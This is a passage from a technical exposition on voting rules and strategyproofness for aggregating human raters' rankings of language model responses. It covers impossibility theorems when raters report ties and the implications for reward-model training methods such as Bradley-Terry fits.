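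However, a Kelly-strategyproof rule does not have to be stable. A computer search by Brandt and Geist found an unstable one that is slightly more selective than the bipartisan set. The two rules differ on a pattern of five responses. Three of the responses form a cycle, and each of these three beats the fourth and loses to the fifth. The fourth beats the fifth. The bipartisan set contains all five responses, while the new rule drops the fifth.

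Real preference data contain far fewer cycles than majorities decided by coin toss. Seedig examined 354 sets of pairwise majorities from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In 345 of them there was a Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet extension would return only that winner. In the other nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, even though one case had 242 alternatives.

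He also simulated 51 voters with consistent rankings, using several models of how people's preferences resemble one another. With ten or more alternatives and reasonable settings, every rule he studied except the top cycle discarded at least three quarters of the alternatives on average. The top cycle was almost as inclusive as the rule that returns every alternative when there is no Condorcet winner. *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016) likewise contrasts the coin-toss results with real preference data.

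These figures suggest that a selective Kelly-strategyproof rule is feasible. But if the alternatives are several wordings of one answer, the contests may be closer than in Seedig's data, and there may perhaps be more cycles.

When there is a Condorcet winner, a lie cannot replace it with a single response that the liar prefers. Suppose $a$ is the Condorcet winner and a rater prefers $b$. His honest ranking already counts for $b$ against $a$, and $b$ still loses. A false report cannot give $b$ another vote against $a$, so he cannot make $b$ the Condorcet winner. At most he can create a cycle by making $a$ lose to a response he likes less than $a$.

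### Fishburn's test and the top cycle

Any rule with large enough choice sets passes Kelly's test, so passing is not much of an achievement in itself. The selective rules pass with smaller choice sets, but most of them fail Fishburn's test, in which the rater knows that a chairman will choose from the set. Brandt and Brill prove that the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set fail it with five raters.

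| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $d \succ e \succ a \succ b \succ c$ |
| 2 | $c \succ b \succ a \succ e \succ d$ |
| 3 | $b \succ c \succ e \succ a \succ d$ |
| 4 | $e \succ a \succ b \succ d \succ c$ |
| 5 | $d \succ c \succ a \succ b \succ e$ |

Both rules return $\{a,b,c\}$, the three responses that rater 1 likes least. If he swaps his last two, reporting $c$ above $b$, the contest between them reverses and both rules return all five responses. Kelly's extension does not compare these two sets. But the lie adds his two favourites and removes nothing, so a chairman will either choose the same response as before or switch to one that rater 1 prefers.

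The rules that pass Kelly's test with strict rankings compare as follows.

| Rule | Pareto-optimal? | Passes Fishburn's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | no | yes |
| Uncovered, minimal covering and bipartisan sets | yes | not with five or more responses |
| Essential set | yes | no |
| Pareto and omninomination rules | yes | yes |

Brandt and Geist proved that, with five or more responses, no neutral rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise contest is both Pareto-optimal and Fishburn-strategyproof. They checked the case of five responses by computer and used a short argument to extend the result to more than five.

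Brandt and Lederer later showed that the top cycle is the only rule that passes Fishburn's test and meets three further conditions: the rule depends only on the majority margins, every non-empty set of responses is the choice set on some profile, and replacing each rater with the same number of identical copies does not change the outcome. The conditions allow a rule to use the size of the margins, but the top cycle depends only on which response wins each majority contest.

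A developer might drop the requirement that every set be attainable and ask only that the rule be neutral and that each response win alone on some profile. Other rules then qualify, but none is more selective than the top cycle, because each always returns a set whose members all beat every response outside it, and the top cycle is the smallest such set.

Brandt and Lederer consider it tolerable that the top cycle can include dominated responses, because a large group seldom agrees unanimously on a pair and most real elections have a Condorcet winner. A developer who disagrees can first delete every Pareto-dominated response and then take the top cycle of the rest. This rule is Pareto-optimal and passes Fishburn's test, whereas taking the top cycle first and then deleting dominated responses does not pass the test. In the example with three raters and four responses, the rule removes $c$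 and returns $\{a,b,d\}$. The theorem does not cover this rule, because margins alone are not enough to determine which responses are dominated. A margin of three could come from three raters who agree unanimously or from 103 raters who are split 53 to 50.

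## What ties in raters' rankings destroy

The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the other selective rules are Kelly-strategyproof if no rater finds two responses equally good. But people who compare language model outputs are often indifferent between two of them, and one such rater among three is enough to make the top cycle manipulable.

### How often raters see no difference

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for one of the answers or call a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were ties.

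Ties are more common when the answers come from similar models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1.8 million Arena votes, raters declared ties in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models, 43% between different sizes of one model and 44% between different versions of one model. Response pairs for reward modelling can be even more alike, since developers often draw both from the same model.

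The likelihood of a tie also depends on the question. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 votes, and found ties 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If both models correctly explain why the sky is blue, a visitor may have little reason to prefer either answer.

When Arena visitors pick a winner between two versions of a model, their votes are more lopsided than the fitted scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that where the scores predict a 70% share, the actual share is about 76%. Many people therefore see no difference between near-copies, while those who see one tend to agree on which is better. A pool of raters may well include both groups.

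Tie rates vary a good deal outside the Arena. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports 26% ties in MultiPref, a preference dataset with four labels for every pair of responses. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people talk to two models at once. Ties made up 10% of judgments about the overall winner and 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety.

The form of the question can create or remove ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a language model acting as the rater gave identical scores to about 67% of pairs when it scored each response separately, but reported only 3.9% ties when it compared the two directly. Some reported ties therefore hide a preference that a better question would reveal.

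Even a low tie rate produces many ties in a long list. Twenty responses make 190 pairs, so a rater who calls a tie on one pair in ten reports 19 ties on average. A theorem that requires every ranking to be strict would then apply to almost no raters.

### One indifferent rater in the three-rater cycle

Suppose that $a$ and $c$ are equally short answers, $b$ is a long one, and rater 3 cares only about length.

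| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ b \succ c$ |
| 2 | $b \succ c \succ a$ |
| 3 | $a \sim c \succ b$ |

This is the circular profile from before, except that rater 3 no longer prefers $c$ to $a$. Response $a$ still beats $b$, and $b$ still beats $c$, each by two to one, but $a$ and $c$ now tie. No single response or pair beats everything outside it, so the top cycle is still $\{a,b,c\}$.

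If rater 3 reports $a \succ c \succ b$, then $a$ beats both other responses and the top cycle is $\{a\}$. He likes $a$ and $c$ equally and prefers both to $b$, so under Kelly's extension he prefers $\{a\}$ to $\{a,b,c\}$. He does at least as well with $a$ as with any response the developers could have picked from the three, and he no longer risks getting $b$.

The same report lost him a chance of getting his favourite when he ranked $c \succ a \succ b$, but he loses nothing by it now that he is indifferent between $a$ and $c$.

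Such a gain can occur even without a cycle. Suppose raters 1 and 2 rank $a \succ b \succ c$, rater 3 ranks $c \succ a \succ b$, and rater 4 ranks $b \succ a \sim c$. Response $a$ is the Condorcet winner, beating $b$ by three to one and $c$ by two to one, so the top cycle is $\{a\}$. If rater 4 instead reports $b \succ c \succ a$, $a$ and $c$ tie and the top cycle grows to $\{a,b,c\}$. Rater 4 now has a chance of getting $b$, and he likes $c$ as much as $a$, so he is no worse off if either of them is chosen. So the high share of Condorcet winners in real preference data is less reassuring when some raters are indifferent.

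### A form that forbids ties

A developer might respond by removing the tie button. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons collected without one. Raters could reject both responses as invalid, but otherwise had to choose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other.

On such a form, rater 3 in the tied cycle has to put either $a$ or $c$ first. Both rankings fit his opinion equally well, but they lead to different results.

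| Rater 3's report | Top cycle |
|---|---|
| $c \succ a \succ b$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ |
| $a \succ c \succ b$ | $\{a\}$ |

If the rater knows how the others have voted, he will mark $a$ as better than $c$. This label contradicts no opinion he holds, so he has not gamed the labels in the sense of giving a false one. But he has chosen strategically between two honest reports, and he is sure to gain from it.

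The report that helps him depends on the other raters' rankings. If raters 1 and 2 swap $a$ and $c$ in their rankings, he gets $\{c\}$ by putting $c$ first and $\{a,b,c\}$ by putting $a$ first. So even a rater who doesn't want to deceive has a reason to find out what the others think.

In the tied cycle, no false report can beat both honest ones, because the only alternative in $\{a\}$ is already one of his favourites. Brandt's theorem still protects raters whose true rankings are strict, because all the reports on the form are strict.

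Keeping the tie button but settling each tie with a coin toss would not help either. Rater 3 would then get $\{a\}$ half the time if he reported his tie, and every time if he marked $a$ as better.

Forced choices may be common even in data that appear to contain only strict preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The labels marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. A rater whose preference is this weak can report whichever response serves his aims as better and hardly feel dishonest.

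### Why no Condorcet extension survives

The tied cycle is a problem for the top cycle in particular. The essential set, which is defined by the two-player game whose payoffs are the majority margins, returns $\{a,c\}$ on that profile. Rater 3 ranks both responses joint first, so he can't gain by misreporting. A developer might hope that some Condorcet extension stays Kelly-strategyproof whenever rankings contain ties.

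Brandt proved that none does if there are at least three responses and raters may report ties. His proof uses three times as many raters as responses. With three responses, the nine raters are as follows.

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $b \sim c \succ a$ |
| 3 and 4 | $a \sim c \succ b$ |
| 5 and 6 | $a \sim b \succ c$ |
| 7 | $c \succ a \succ b$ |
| 8 | $a \succ b \succ c$ |
| 9 | $b \succ c \succ a$ |

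The first six raters cancel out on every pair, so the last three produce the familiar cycle, with a margin of 1 on each pair. Any rule must return at least one response. Suppose it returns $b$, perhaps with others.

Raters 3 and 4 both put $b$ last and are indifferent between $a$ and $c$. If they switch to $a \succ c \succ b$, one after the other, response $a$'s one-vote loss to $c$ becomes a one-vote win. Since $a$ already beat $b$ by one vote, it becomes the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet extension must return $\{a\}$.

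Response $b$ therefore drops out at one of the two switches. If it drops out when rater 3 switches, he has replaced a set containing his worst response with one containing only his favourites, which is a sure gain for him. If $b$ survives that switch, rater 4 makes the same gain when he switches. The profile is symmetric in the three responses, so the argument also works if the rule returns $a$ or $c$, with the two raters who put that response last in place of raters 3 and 4.

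For a list of 20 responses, this construction needs 60 raters. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and colleagues lowered the requirement to four raters, however long the list. If ties are possible, no Condorcet extension is Kelly-strategyproof with at least three responses and at least four raters.

### Rules that use only majority margins

No longer requiring a rule to choose Condorcet winners does not solve the problem if the rule still relies on majority margins. In *Voting with Ties*, Brandt and colleagues call a rule pairwise if its choice set depends only on these margins. They prove, by comparing five profiles, that with at least three responses and three raters, no pairwise rule is both Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof.

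| Profile | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $b \succ c \succ a$ | $c \succ a \succ b$ | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$ |
| 2 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $b \succ a \sim c$ | $c \succ a \succ b$ | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $a$ ties $c$ |
| 3 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $b \succ c \succ a$ | $a \sim c \succ b$ | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $a$ ties $c$ |
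| 4 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $b \succ c \succ a$ | $a \succ c \succ b$ | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $a$ beats $c$ |
| 5 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $a \sim b \sim c$ | $a \sim b \sim c$ | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $a$ beats $c$ |

Every win in the table is by a margin of 1. Profile 3 is the tied cycle from above.

Suppose a rule is pairwise, Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof. On profile 1 it returns at least one response. We can assume it returns $b$, because the three responses are symmetric in the cycle and we could otherwise rename them and run the same argument.

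Profiles 2 and 3 have the same margins, so the rule must return the same set on both. Call this set $S$.

If $S$ does not contain $b$, rater 2 can gain on profile 2. He ranks $b$ first and is indifferent between $a$ and $c$, so an honest report gets him only his worst responses. By reporting $b \succ c \succ a$, he turns profile 2 into profile 1, where the choice set contains $b$. Any other response in that set is at least as good for him as those he gets by reporting honestly.

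If $S$ contains $b$, rater 3 can gain on profile 3 by reporting $a \succ c \succ b$, which turns it into profile 4. Profile 4 has the same margins as profile 5, where $a$ dominates both other responses and a Pareto-optimal rule must return $\{a\}$. Rater 3 therefore replaces a set containing $b$, which he ranks last, with a set containing only $a$, one of his favourites.

Every possible $S$ lets one of the two raters gain, so no such rule exists. The top cycle fails on profile 3, where $S$ is $\{a,b,c\}$. The essential set avoids failing on profile 3 by choosing $\{a,c\}$, but that choice makes it fail on profile 2, where rater 2 can turn $\{a,c\}$ into $\{a,b,c\}$.

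The argument does not depend on the two raters in profile 5 who have no opinion. Suppose instead that the three raters rank $a \succ b \succ c$, $a \sim b \succ c$ and $c \succ a \sim b$. The margins are the same as in profile 4, and $a$ dominates $b$. A Pareto-optimal pairwise rule therefore leaves $b$ out on profile 4, which is all that rater 3 needs, because he likes $a$ and $c$ equally.

The result extends to more raters because adding people who are indifferent between all responses changes no margin. It extends to longer lists because a Pareto-optimal rule never returns added responses that every original rater puts last. Any rule that worked in the larger case would therefore also work for three raters and three responses.

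The theorem needs all of its conditions. The Borda count is pairwise and Pareto-optimal but not Kelly-strategyproof. A rule that always returns every response is pairwise and Kelly-strategyproof but not Pareto-optimal. The Pareto rule is Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof, even with ties, but it is not pairwise, because it returns all three responses on profile 4 and only $a$ on profile 5, although the two profiles have identical margins.

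### Rules that use only the winner of each pair

Several of the selective rules, including the top cycle and the uncovered set, use even less information. They are majoritarian, which means they depend only on which response wins each pairwise contest or whether it is a tie. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and colleagues replace Pareto-optimality for these rules with non-imposition, a much milder condition that requires every response to be the sole winner on at least one profile. With at least three responses and three raters, no majoritarian rule is both non-imposing and Kelly-strategyproof.

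The proof first shows that such a rule must be a Condorcet extension. Suppose $a$ wins alone on some profile, and let the raters, one at a time, move $a$ to sole first place. After each move $a$ must still win alone, because otherwise a rater whose only true favourite was $a$ could submit the earlier ranking and get $\{a\}$. For the same reason, the raters can then reorder the other responses freely without changing the result. Because the rule depends only on who wins each contest, $a$ must win alone on every profile where it is the Condorcet winner.

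With four or more raters, the theorem about Condorcet extensions then applies. With three raters and three responses, the five-profile argument works with one change. Response $a$ is the Condorcet winner on profile 4, so the rule must return $\{a\}$ there, whether or not the rule is Pareto-optimal.

Two weaker guarantees still hold when rankings contain ties. Brandt's proof for set-monotonic rules carries over under Nehring's more lenient test, which counts a move as manipulation only if every new winner is strictly better for the rater than every old one. Rater 3's move from $\{a,b,c\}$ to $\{a\}$ does not count, because $a$ belongs to both sets. This guarantee helps a developer little, since rater 3 has as good a reason to make the move as before. The second guarantee is that, even with ties, abstaining gives no rater a sure gain under the top cycle, the uncovered set, the minimal covering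 set or the essential set.

### How a computer found the proof

Brandt and colleagues found the five-profile proof with a SAT solver, though it is short enough to check by hand. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Three responses can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. If it does not matter which rater submits which ranking, three raters can produce 455 different profiles. A rule assigns one of the seven non-empty sets of responses to each profile, so there are $7^{455}$ rules, a 385-digit number that is too large for anyone to check them one by one.

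The formula has 3,185 variables, one for each combination of a profile and a set. A variable is true if the rule returns that set on that profile. Some clauses require every profile to get exactly one set. Others exclude sets with dominated responses, or require profiles with equal margins to get the same set. Kelly-strategyproofness becomes a long list of forbidden combinations. For example, profile 3 cannot get $\{a,b,c\}$ while profile 4 gets $\{a\}$, because rater 3 could then gain by lying.

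Suitable values would have described a rule with all the required properties, but the solver found that no such values exist. This result doesn't explain why, so the researchers used other programs to search for a minimal unsatisfiable core, a group of clauses that contradict one another but would no longer do so if any one were removed. They looked for a core that involved as few profiles as possible, because a human reader has to follow each one.

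The smallest core found used nine profiles, and a further program showed that no proof of this kind can use fewer. The written version lists only five because it assumes that the rule returns $b$ on profile 1, and this case stands in for those where it returns $a$ or $c$. The solver also confirmed that the impossibility disappears with only two raters or only two responses, so the bounds are tight.

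Other theorems are harder to reduce to a short proof. The same researchers needed 21 profiles to prove that no anonymous, Pareto-optimal rule passes Fishburn's test with ties, and they showed that at least 19 are necessary. They verified the argument with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, which removed any need to trust the code that had produced the formula.

### Which training methods fall under the theorem

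Whether a training method uses only majority margins depends largely on what it does with ties. Suppose all $n$ raters label a pair, $w$ of them prefer $a$, $l$ prefer $c$ and $t$ call a tie. If the developers credit each response with half a win for every tie, the share of wins for $a$ is

$$\frac{w + t/2}{n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w-l}{2n}.$$

With the number of raters fixed, this share depends only on the margin $w-l$. If every rater labels every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit to these shares is therefore pairwise, and so is direct preference optimization on the same data.

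The fit fails Kelly's test even with strict rankings because it follows the Borda count. The theorem shows that when rankings can contain ties, no other way of processing the half-win shares would pass either. For example, replacing the Borda ranking with the essential set would protect raters with strict rankings but not rater 2 on profile 2.

Developers often count a tie as half a win when they compare finished models. The AI company Cohere does this in the human evaluations described in *Command A* (2025). According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena treats a tie as a simultaneous win and loss, which has the same effect.

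Researchers in reward modelling often discard ties. *ResponseRank* leaves them out of training and testing, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) excludes them before calculating what share of raters prefer each response. Wang and colleagues use a form with no tie option, but they average the three ratings that agree most closely and leave a pair out of training if the average rounds to zero.

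Discarding ties changes the fitted scores. Suppose two raters prefer $a$ to $c$, one prefers $c$ to $a$, and a fourth is indifferent. If we discard the tie and fit scores to this pair alone, $a$ leads by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If we count the tie as half a win for each, $a$ has 2.5 wins to 1.5 and leads by 0.51. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties made ratings of language models 1 to 3% better at predicting later votes, which is a statistical reason to discard them.

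Discarding ties also takes the method outside the theorem. On profile 4, $a$ beats $b$ by two votes to one, and on profile 5 by one vote to none. The margins are equal but the remaining labels differ, so a rule that uses the separate counts can distinguish profile 5, where $a$ dominates $b$, from profile 4, where it does not. The Bradley-Terry fit is still not safe, because the earlier lie with 18 labels involved no ties and discarding them would have made no difference. But the separate counts allow the use of a different rule, such as the Pareto rule, which half-win shares do not.

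Some developers treat a tie as an outcome with a probability of its own. *Reward Lightning* (2026) does this for a reward model that judges generated videos, because the plain Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos clearly different scores. Bakshi and colleagues use a version by the statistician Roger Davidson. With $d = r(a)-r(c)$, the probabilities of a win for $a$, a win for $c$ and a tie are proportional to $e^{d/2}$, $e^{-d/2}$ and a number $\nu$. The logarithm of the likelihood of the labels on this pair is then

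$$\frac{w-l}{2}\,d + t\ln\nu - n\ln\big(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu\big).$$

If the developers fix $\nu$ in advance, the term with $t$ does not depend on the scores. The best scores then depend only on the margins, and the theorem applies even though the model seems to take ties into account. If the developers estimate $\nu$ from the data, the total number of ties affects $\nu$ and therefore the scores, so the method is no longer strictly pairwise.

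If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, they keep only each pair's winner, so the theorem on majoritarian rules applies. Neither theorem formally applies when raters must give strict labels, because the proofs require tied rankings that raters can't submit, but indifferent raters still face the strategic choice described above.

A developer who wants to keep other rules available should therefore store wins, losses and ties separately for each pair.

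## Which rules survive ties and how many responses they keep

A developer who stores wins, losses and ties separately for each pair can apply the Pareto rule, which drops a response whenever some rival has at least one win and no losses against it. This rule is anonymous, neutral and Pareto-optimal, and it is Kelly-strategyproof even with ties. But it often drops very few responses, and later theorems show that most other rules that are Kelly-strategyproof with ties have the same problem.

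### Why the Pareto rule passes

On a finite list, every dominated response is dominated by a Pareto-optimal one. Only another of a rater's favourites can dominate one of his favourites, so the choice set always contains at least one of each rater's favourites.

Suppose a rater gets the set $Y$ if he is honest and $X$ if he lies, and that he prefers $X$ to $Y$ under Kelly's extension. Since $Y$ contains one of his favourites, $X$ must consist entirely of his favourites. $Y$ must also contain some $y$ that is not a favourite, or he would gain nothing. The lie removed $y$, so some $x$ in $X$ dominates $y$ in the false profile. Every other rater therefore likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and the liar truly prefers $x$ to $y$. So $x$ already dominated $y$ in the honest profile, and $y$ could not have been in $Y$. Brandt and colleagues give a similar proof in *Voting with Ties*.

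The omninomination rule, which returns every response that some rater ranks first or joint first, remains Kelly-strategyproof with ties. An honest report puts all of a rater's favourites in the choice set, so he could gain only by removing other responses. He cannot remove those, because each is another rater's favourite. With ties, however, the rule is no longer Pareto-optimal. If one rater reports $a \sim b$ and another $a \succ b$, it returns both responses even though $a$ dominates $b$.

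Deleting the dominated responses solves this problem. The resulting rule is still Kelly-strategyproof and can be more selective than the Pareto rule. For example, if one rater ranks $a \succ b \succ c$ and another ranks $c \succ b \succ a$, the Pareto rule returns all three responses, while this rule returns $\{a,c\}$. It drops $b$, the compromise, which a developer might have preferred to keep.

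### Nominators and decisive groups

Under all three rules every rater is a nominator, meaning that at least one of his favourites is always in the choice set. Brandt and colleagues show in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* that this is hard to avoid. They call a group **nominating** if the choice set always contains at least one of the members' shared favourites when they all submit the same ranking, and **decisive** if it then contains only shared favourites.

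The main lemma applies to any Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof rule with at least three responses and two raters. Under such a rule, a group of raters is not nominating exactly when the raters outside it are decisive. For example, if rater 1 is not a nominator, the others can dictate the result by agreeing on a ranking.

The argument starts from a profile on which none of rater 1's favourites wins. The other raters, one at a time, move all the winners to joint first place. No new response can enter the choice set, because if one did, a rater who truly ranked the old winners joint first could gain by returning to his earlier report. Breaking the ties in rater 1's report and applying Pareto-optimality then leaves a single winning response $a$.

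Next, the others rank $a$ first and one of rater 1's favourites, $b$, second, so that $b$ dominates everything except $a$. Rater 1 moves $b$ to the top and $a$ to the bottom. If this brought $b into the choice set, he would have gained, so $a$ still wins alone. Since $a$ is now his last choice, any other result would be a gain for him, so no report of his can change the result. The others can therefore make $a$ win whatever he reports.

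They can do the same for any other response. Suppose they rank $a$ and $b$ joint first while rater 1 prefers $b$ to $a$ but likes a third response best. The choice set stays within $\{a,b\}$, and $b$ dominates $a$, so $b$ wins alone. The rest of the argument for $a$ then applies to $b$.

Under an anonymous rule, no group of half the raters or fewer can be decisive, because two separate groups of that size could demand different winners. Every majority is therefore nominating. Whether a single rater is a nominator depends on the information the rule uses.

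### Rules that use the counts for each pair

Brandt and colleagues call a rule support-based if it depends only on how many raters strictly prefer $x$ to $y$, for every pair of responses $x$ and $y$. With a fixed number of raters, these are the rules a developer can compute from separate counts of wins, losses and ties. They include the Borda count, the top cycle and the Pareto rule. With at least three responses, every support-based rule that is Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof makes every rater a nominator.

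The case of three raters and three responses has a short proof. Suppose some rater is not a nominator. The counts don't identify raters, so no rater is a nominator. By the lemma, any two raters can then make a response win by both ranking it first.

| Profile | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Choice set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ c \succ b$ | $c \succ b \succ a$ | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $\{a\}$ |
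| 2 | $a \succ c \succ b$ | $c \succ b \succ a$ | $a \sim b \succ c$ | within $\{a,b\}$ |
| 3 | $a \succ c \succ b$ | $c \succ a \sim b$ | $b \succ a \succ c$ | within $\{a,b\}$ |
| 4 | $a \succ c \succ b$ | $c \succ b \succ a$ | $b \succ a \succ c$ | $\{b\}$ |

On profile 1, raters 1 and 3 both rank $a$ first. On profile 2, $c$ cannot win, because rater 3 could get $\{a\}$ by returning to his earlier report. Profile 3 has the same counts as profile 2, since raters 2 and 3 have only swapped their opinions on $a$ and $b$. On profile 3, rater 2 gets only his worst responses, so switching to his report in profile 4 cannot add $c$ to the chosen set. If the rule chose $\{a\}$ or $\{a,b\}$ on profile 4, rater 2 could join rater 3 in ranking $b$ first and get $\{b\}$, which he prefers. So the rule must choose $\{b\}$ on profile 4.

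But profile 4 is a cycle in which the three responses are symmetric, so repeating the argument with the responses and raters renamed shows that $a$ must also win alone, which is impossible. For larger pools, the same exchange of opinions shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until two disjoint groups can force different winners.

The Pareto rule meets all the conditions of this theorem. Lederer (2020), in *Kelly-strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, proved that with three or four responses it is the only support-based rule that is neutral, Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof. The same holds with five or more if a chosen response must also stay chosen when its pairwise counts improve and nothing else changes. Without that extra condition, he found a slightly more selective rule that also meets the other conditions.

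Careless labels make the Pareto rule even less selective. Suppose 100 raters all prefer $a$ to $b$, and each has a 1% chance of clicking on the wrong side. The probability of at least one wrong click is 63%, and one is enough to stop $a$ from dominating $b$.

### Rules that use the positions of each response

A developer might instead record the positions that raters gave each response, but not who gave them. A rule that needs only this information, such as plurality or the Borda count, is called rank-based. When ties are possible, a response's position consists of the number of responses above it and the number tied with it.

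Brandt and colleagues prove that no rank-based rule is both Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof if there are at least four responses and three raters, or at least five responses and two raters. This is partly because positions alone do not determine which responses are dominated.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | $a$ dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \sim b \succ c \sim d$ | $c \sim d \succ a \sim b$ | $a \succ b \sim c \sim d$ | $b$ |
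| $a \sim c \succ b \sim d$ | $b \sim d \succ a \sim c$ | $a \succ b \sim c \sim d$ | $c$ |
| $a \sim d \succ b \sim c$ | $b \sim c \succ a \sim d$ | $a \succ b \sim c \sim d$ | $d$ |

Each response has the same list of positions in all three profiles, so a rank-based rule must return the same set every time. If the rule is Pareto-optimal, that set is $\{a\}$. Rater 2 ranks $a$ joint last, so he is not a nominator. Any two of the three raters are then decisive, by anonymity and the lemma.

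Kelly-strategyproofness now leads to a contradiction. When raters 2 and 3 both report $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$, the only winner is $a$. Rater 2 then changes his report.

| Profile | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $b \sim d \succ c \succ a$ | $a \sim c \succ b \succ d$ | $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$ |
| B | $c \sim d \succ b \succ a$ | $a \sim b \succ c \succ d$ | $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$ |
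| C | $c \sim d \succ b \succ a$ | $a \sim b \succ c \succ d$ | $a \sim b \succ c \succ d$ |

Only $a$ and $c$ can win on profile A, because otherwise rater 2 could return to his earlier report and get $\{a\}$. For the same reason, only $a$ and $b$ can win on profile B. The two profiles contain the same positions, so the rule must return the same set on both, and that set can only be $\{a\}$. Since $a$ is rater 1's last choice, he cannot change this result by reordering the other responses. Rater 3 can therefore make the same changes as rater 2, and $a$ must win alone on profile C even though $b$ dominates $a$ there.

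If every ranking is strict, some quite selective rank-based rules are Kelly-strategyproof. One such rule returns the response with the most first places and the one with the second most, along with any that tie for second. If all the raters agree on a favourite, it returns that response alone. The theorem shows that no version of this rule for rankings with ties can be Kelly-strategyproof and still return a unanimous favourite alone.

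### The Condorcet loser

A response is the Condorcet loser if it loses to every other response in pairwise majority comparison. A rule is non-imposing if every response wins alone on some profile. With at least three responses and four raters, no Kelly-strategyproof rule is non-imposing and always excludes the Condorcet loser. Brandt and colleagues prove this without assuming anonymity, neutrality or Pareto-optimality.

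Their proof uses vetoing groups, whose members can always exclude a response by all submitting the same ranking with that response alone in last place. Under a non-imposing Kelly-strategyproof rule, a group is vetoing exactly when it is decisive. A response that a majority ranks last is the Condorcet loser, so if the rule never returned Condorcet losers, every majority would have a veto and therefore complete control. For four raters, Brandt and colleagues then reach by two routes a profile in which two raters rank $a$ first and two rank $b$ first. One route implies that $a$ must win alone and the other that $b$ must, which is a contradiction.

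The Pareto rule can keep a response that nearly every rater ranks last. If 99 raters rank $a \succ b \succ c$ and one ranks $c \succ a \succ b$, the rule returns $\{a,c\}$, although $c$ loses to both $a$ and $b$ by 99 to 1. Another Kelly-strategyproof rule returns every response except the Condorcet loser, so with three or more responses it always returns at least two, even if all the raters agree on the best one.

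A developer might settle for excluding any response that a majority ranks alone in last place. Brandt and colleagues found by computer that an anonymous, non-imposing and Kelly-strategyproof rule can do this with up to three responses and six raters. They suspect that no such rule can do it in larger cases.

### A rule that can ignore one rater

A rule can be anonymous, Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof without making every rater a nominator. Brandt and colleagues construct such a rule for three or more raters by adding a second way for $a$ to eliminate $b$. The added elimination applies when all raters but one have $a$ among their favourites, at least two prefer $a$ to $b$, and only one prefers $b$ to $a$. In the example with 99 raters against one, this rule returns $\{a\}$.

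Pairwise counts alone don't determine the rule's output. Suppose two raters report $a \succ b \succ c$ and one reports $c \succ b \succ a$. Two of the three rank $a$ first, so the rule returns $\{a\}$. If the rankings are instead $c \succ a \succ b$, $b \succ a \succ c$ and $a \succ b \succ c$, the pairwise counts are the same but the rule returns all three responses.

The extra condition no longer applies once there are two dissenters, so the rule gives little protection in a large pool. Brandt and colleagues leave open how large a group an anonymous rule of this kind could ignore. The lemma shows only that it cannot ignore a majority. A Kelly-strategyproof rule that ignores the most eccentric 5% of raters might therefore exist, but it would have to use more than pairwise counts or positions.

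### More raters, larger sets

Suppose that four responses are the sole favourites of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of a population, and that developers draw $n$ raters from it at random. A response with share $p$ has no supporter among them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The omninomination rule therefore keeps on average

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} \big(1 - (1-p_j)^n\big)$$

responses.

| Raters | Average number kept | Chance that the 2% response stays |
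|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.74 | 6% |
| 10 | 2.64 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.87 | 87% |

Adding raters here makes the verdict less clear, although developers normally add them to make it clearer. If 20 responses are each the favourite of 5% of people, ten raters would leave 8.0 responses on average and 100 raters would leave 19.9. Any rule under which every rater is a nominator keeps at least this many, because each rater in the example has only one favourite.

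Indifference can make the sets smaller, because when a rater has several favourites, only one of them is guaranteed to be kept. If some response is among every rater's favourites, the Pareto rule returns only such responses, because they dominate all others. This might happen with easy factual questions, where every rater accepts the same correct answer and some also accept others.

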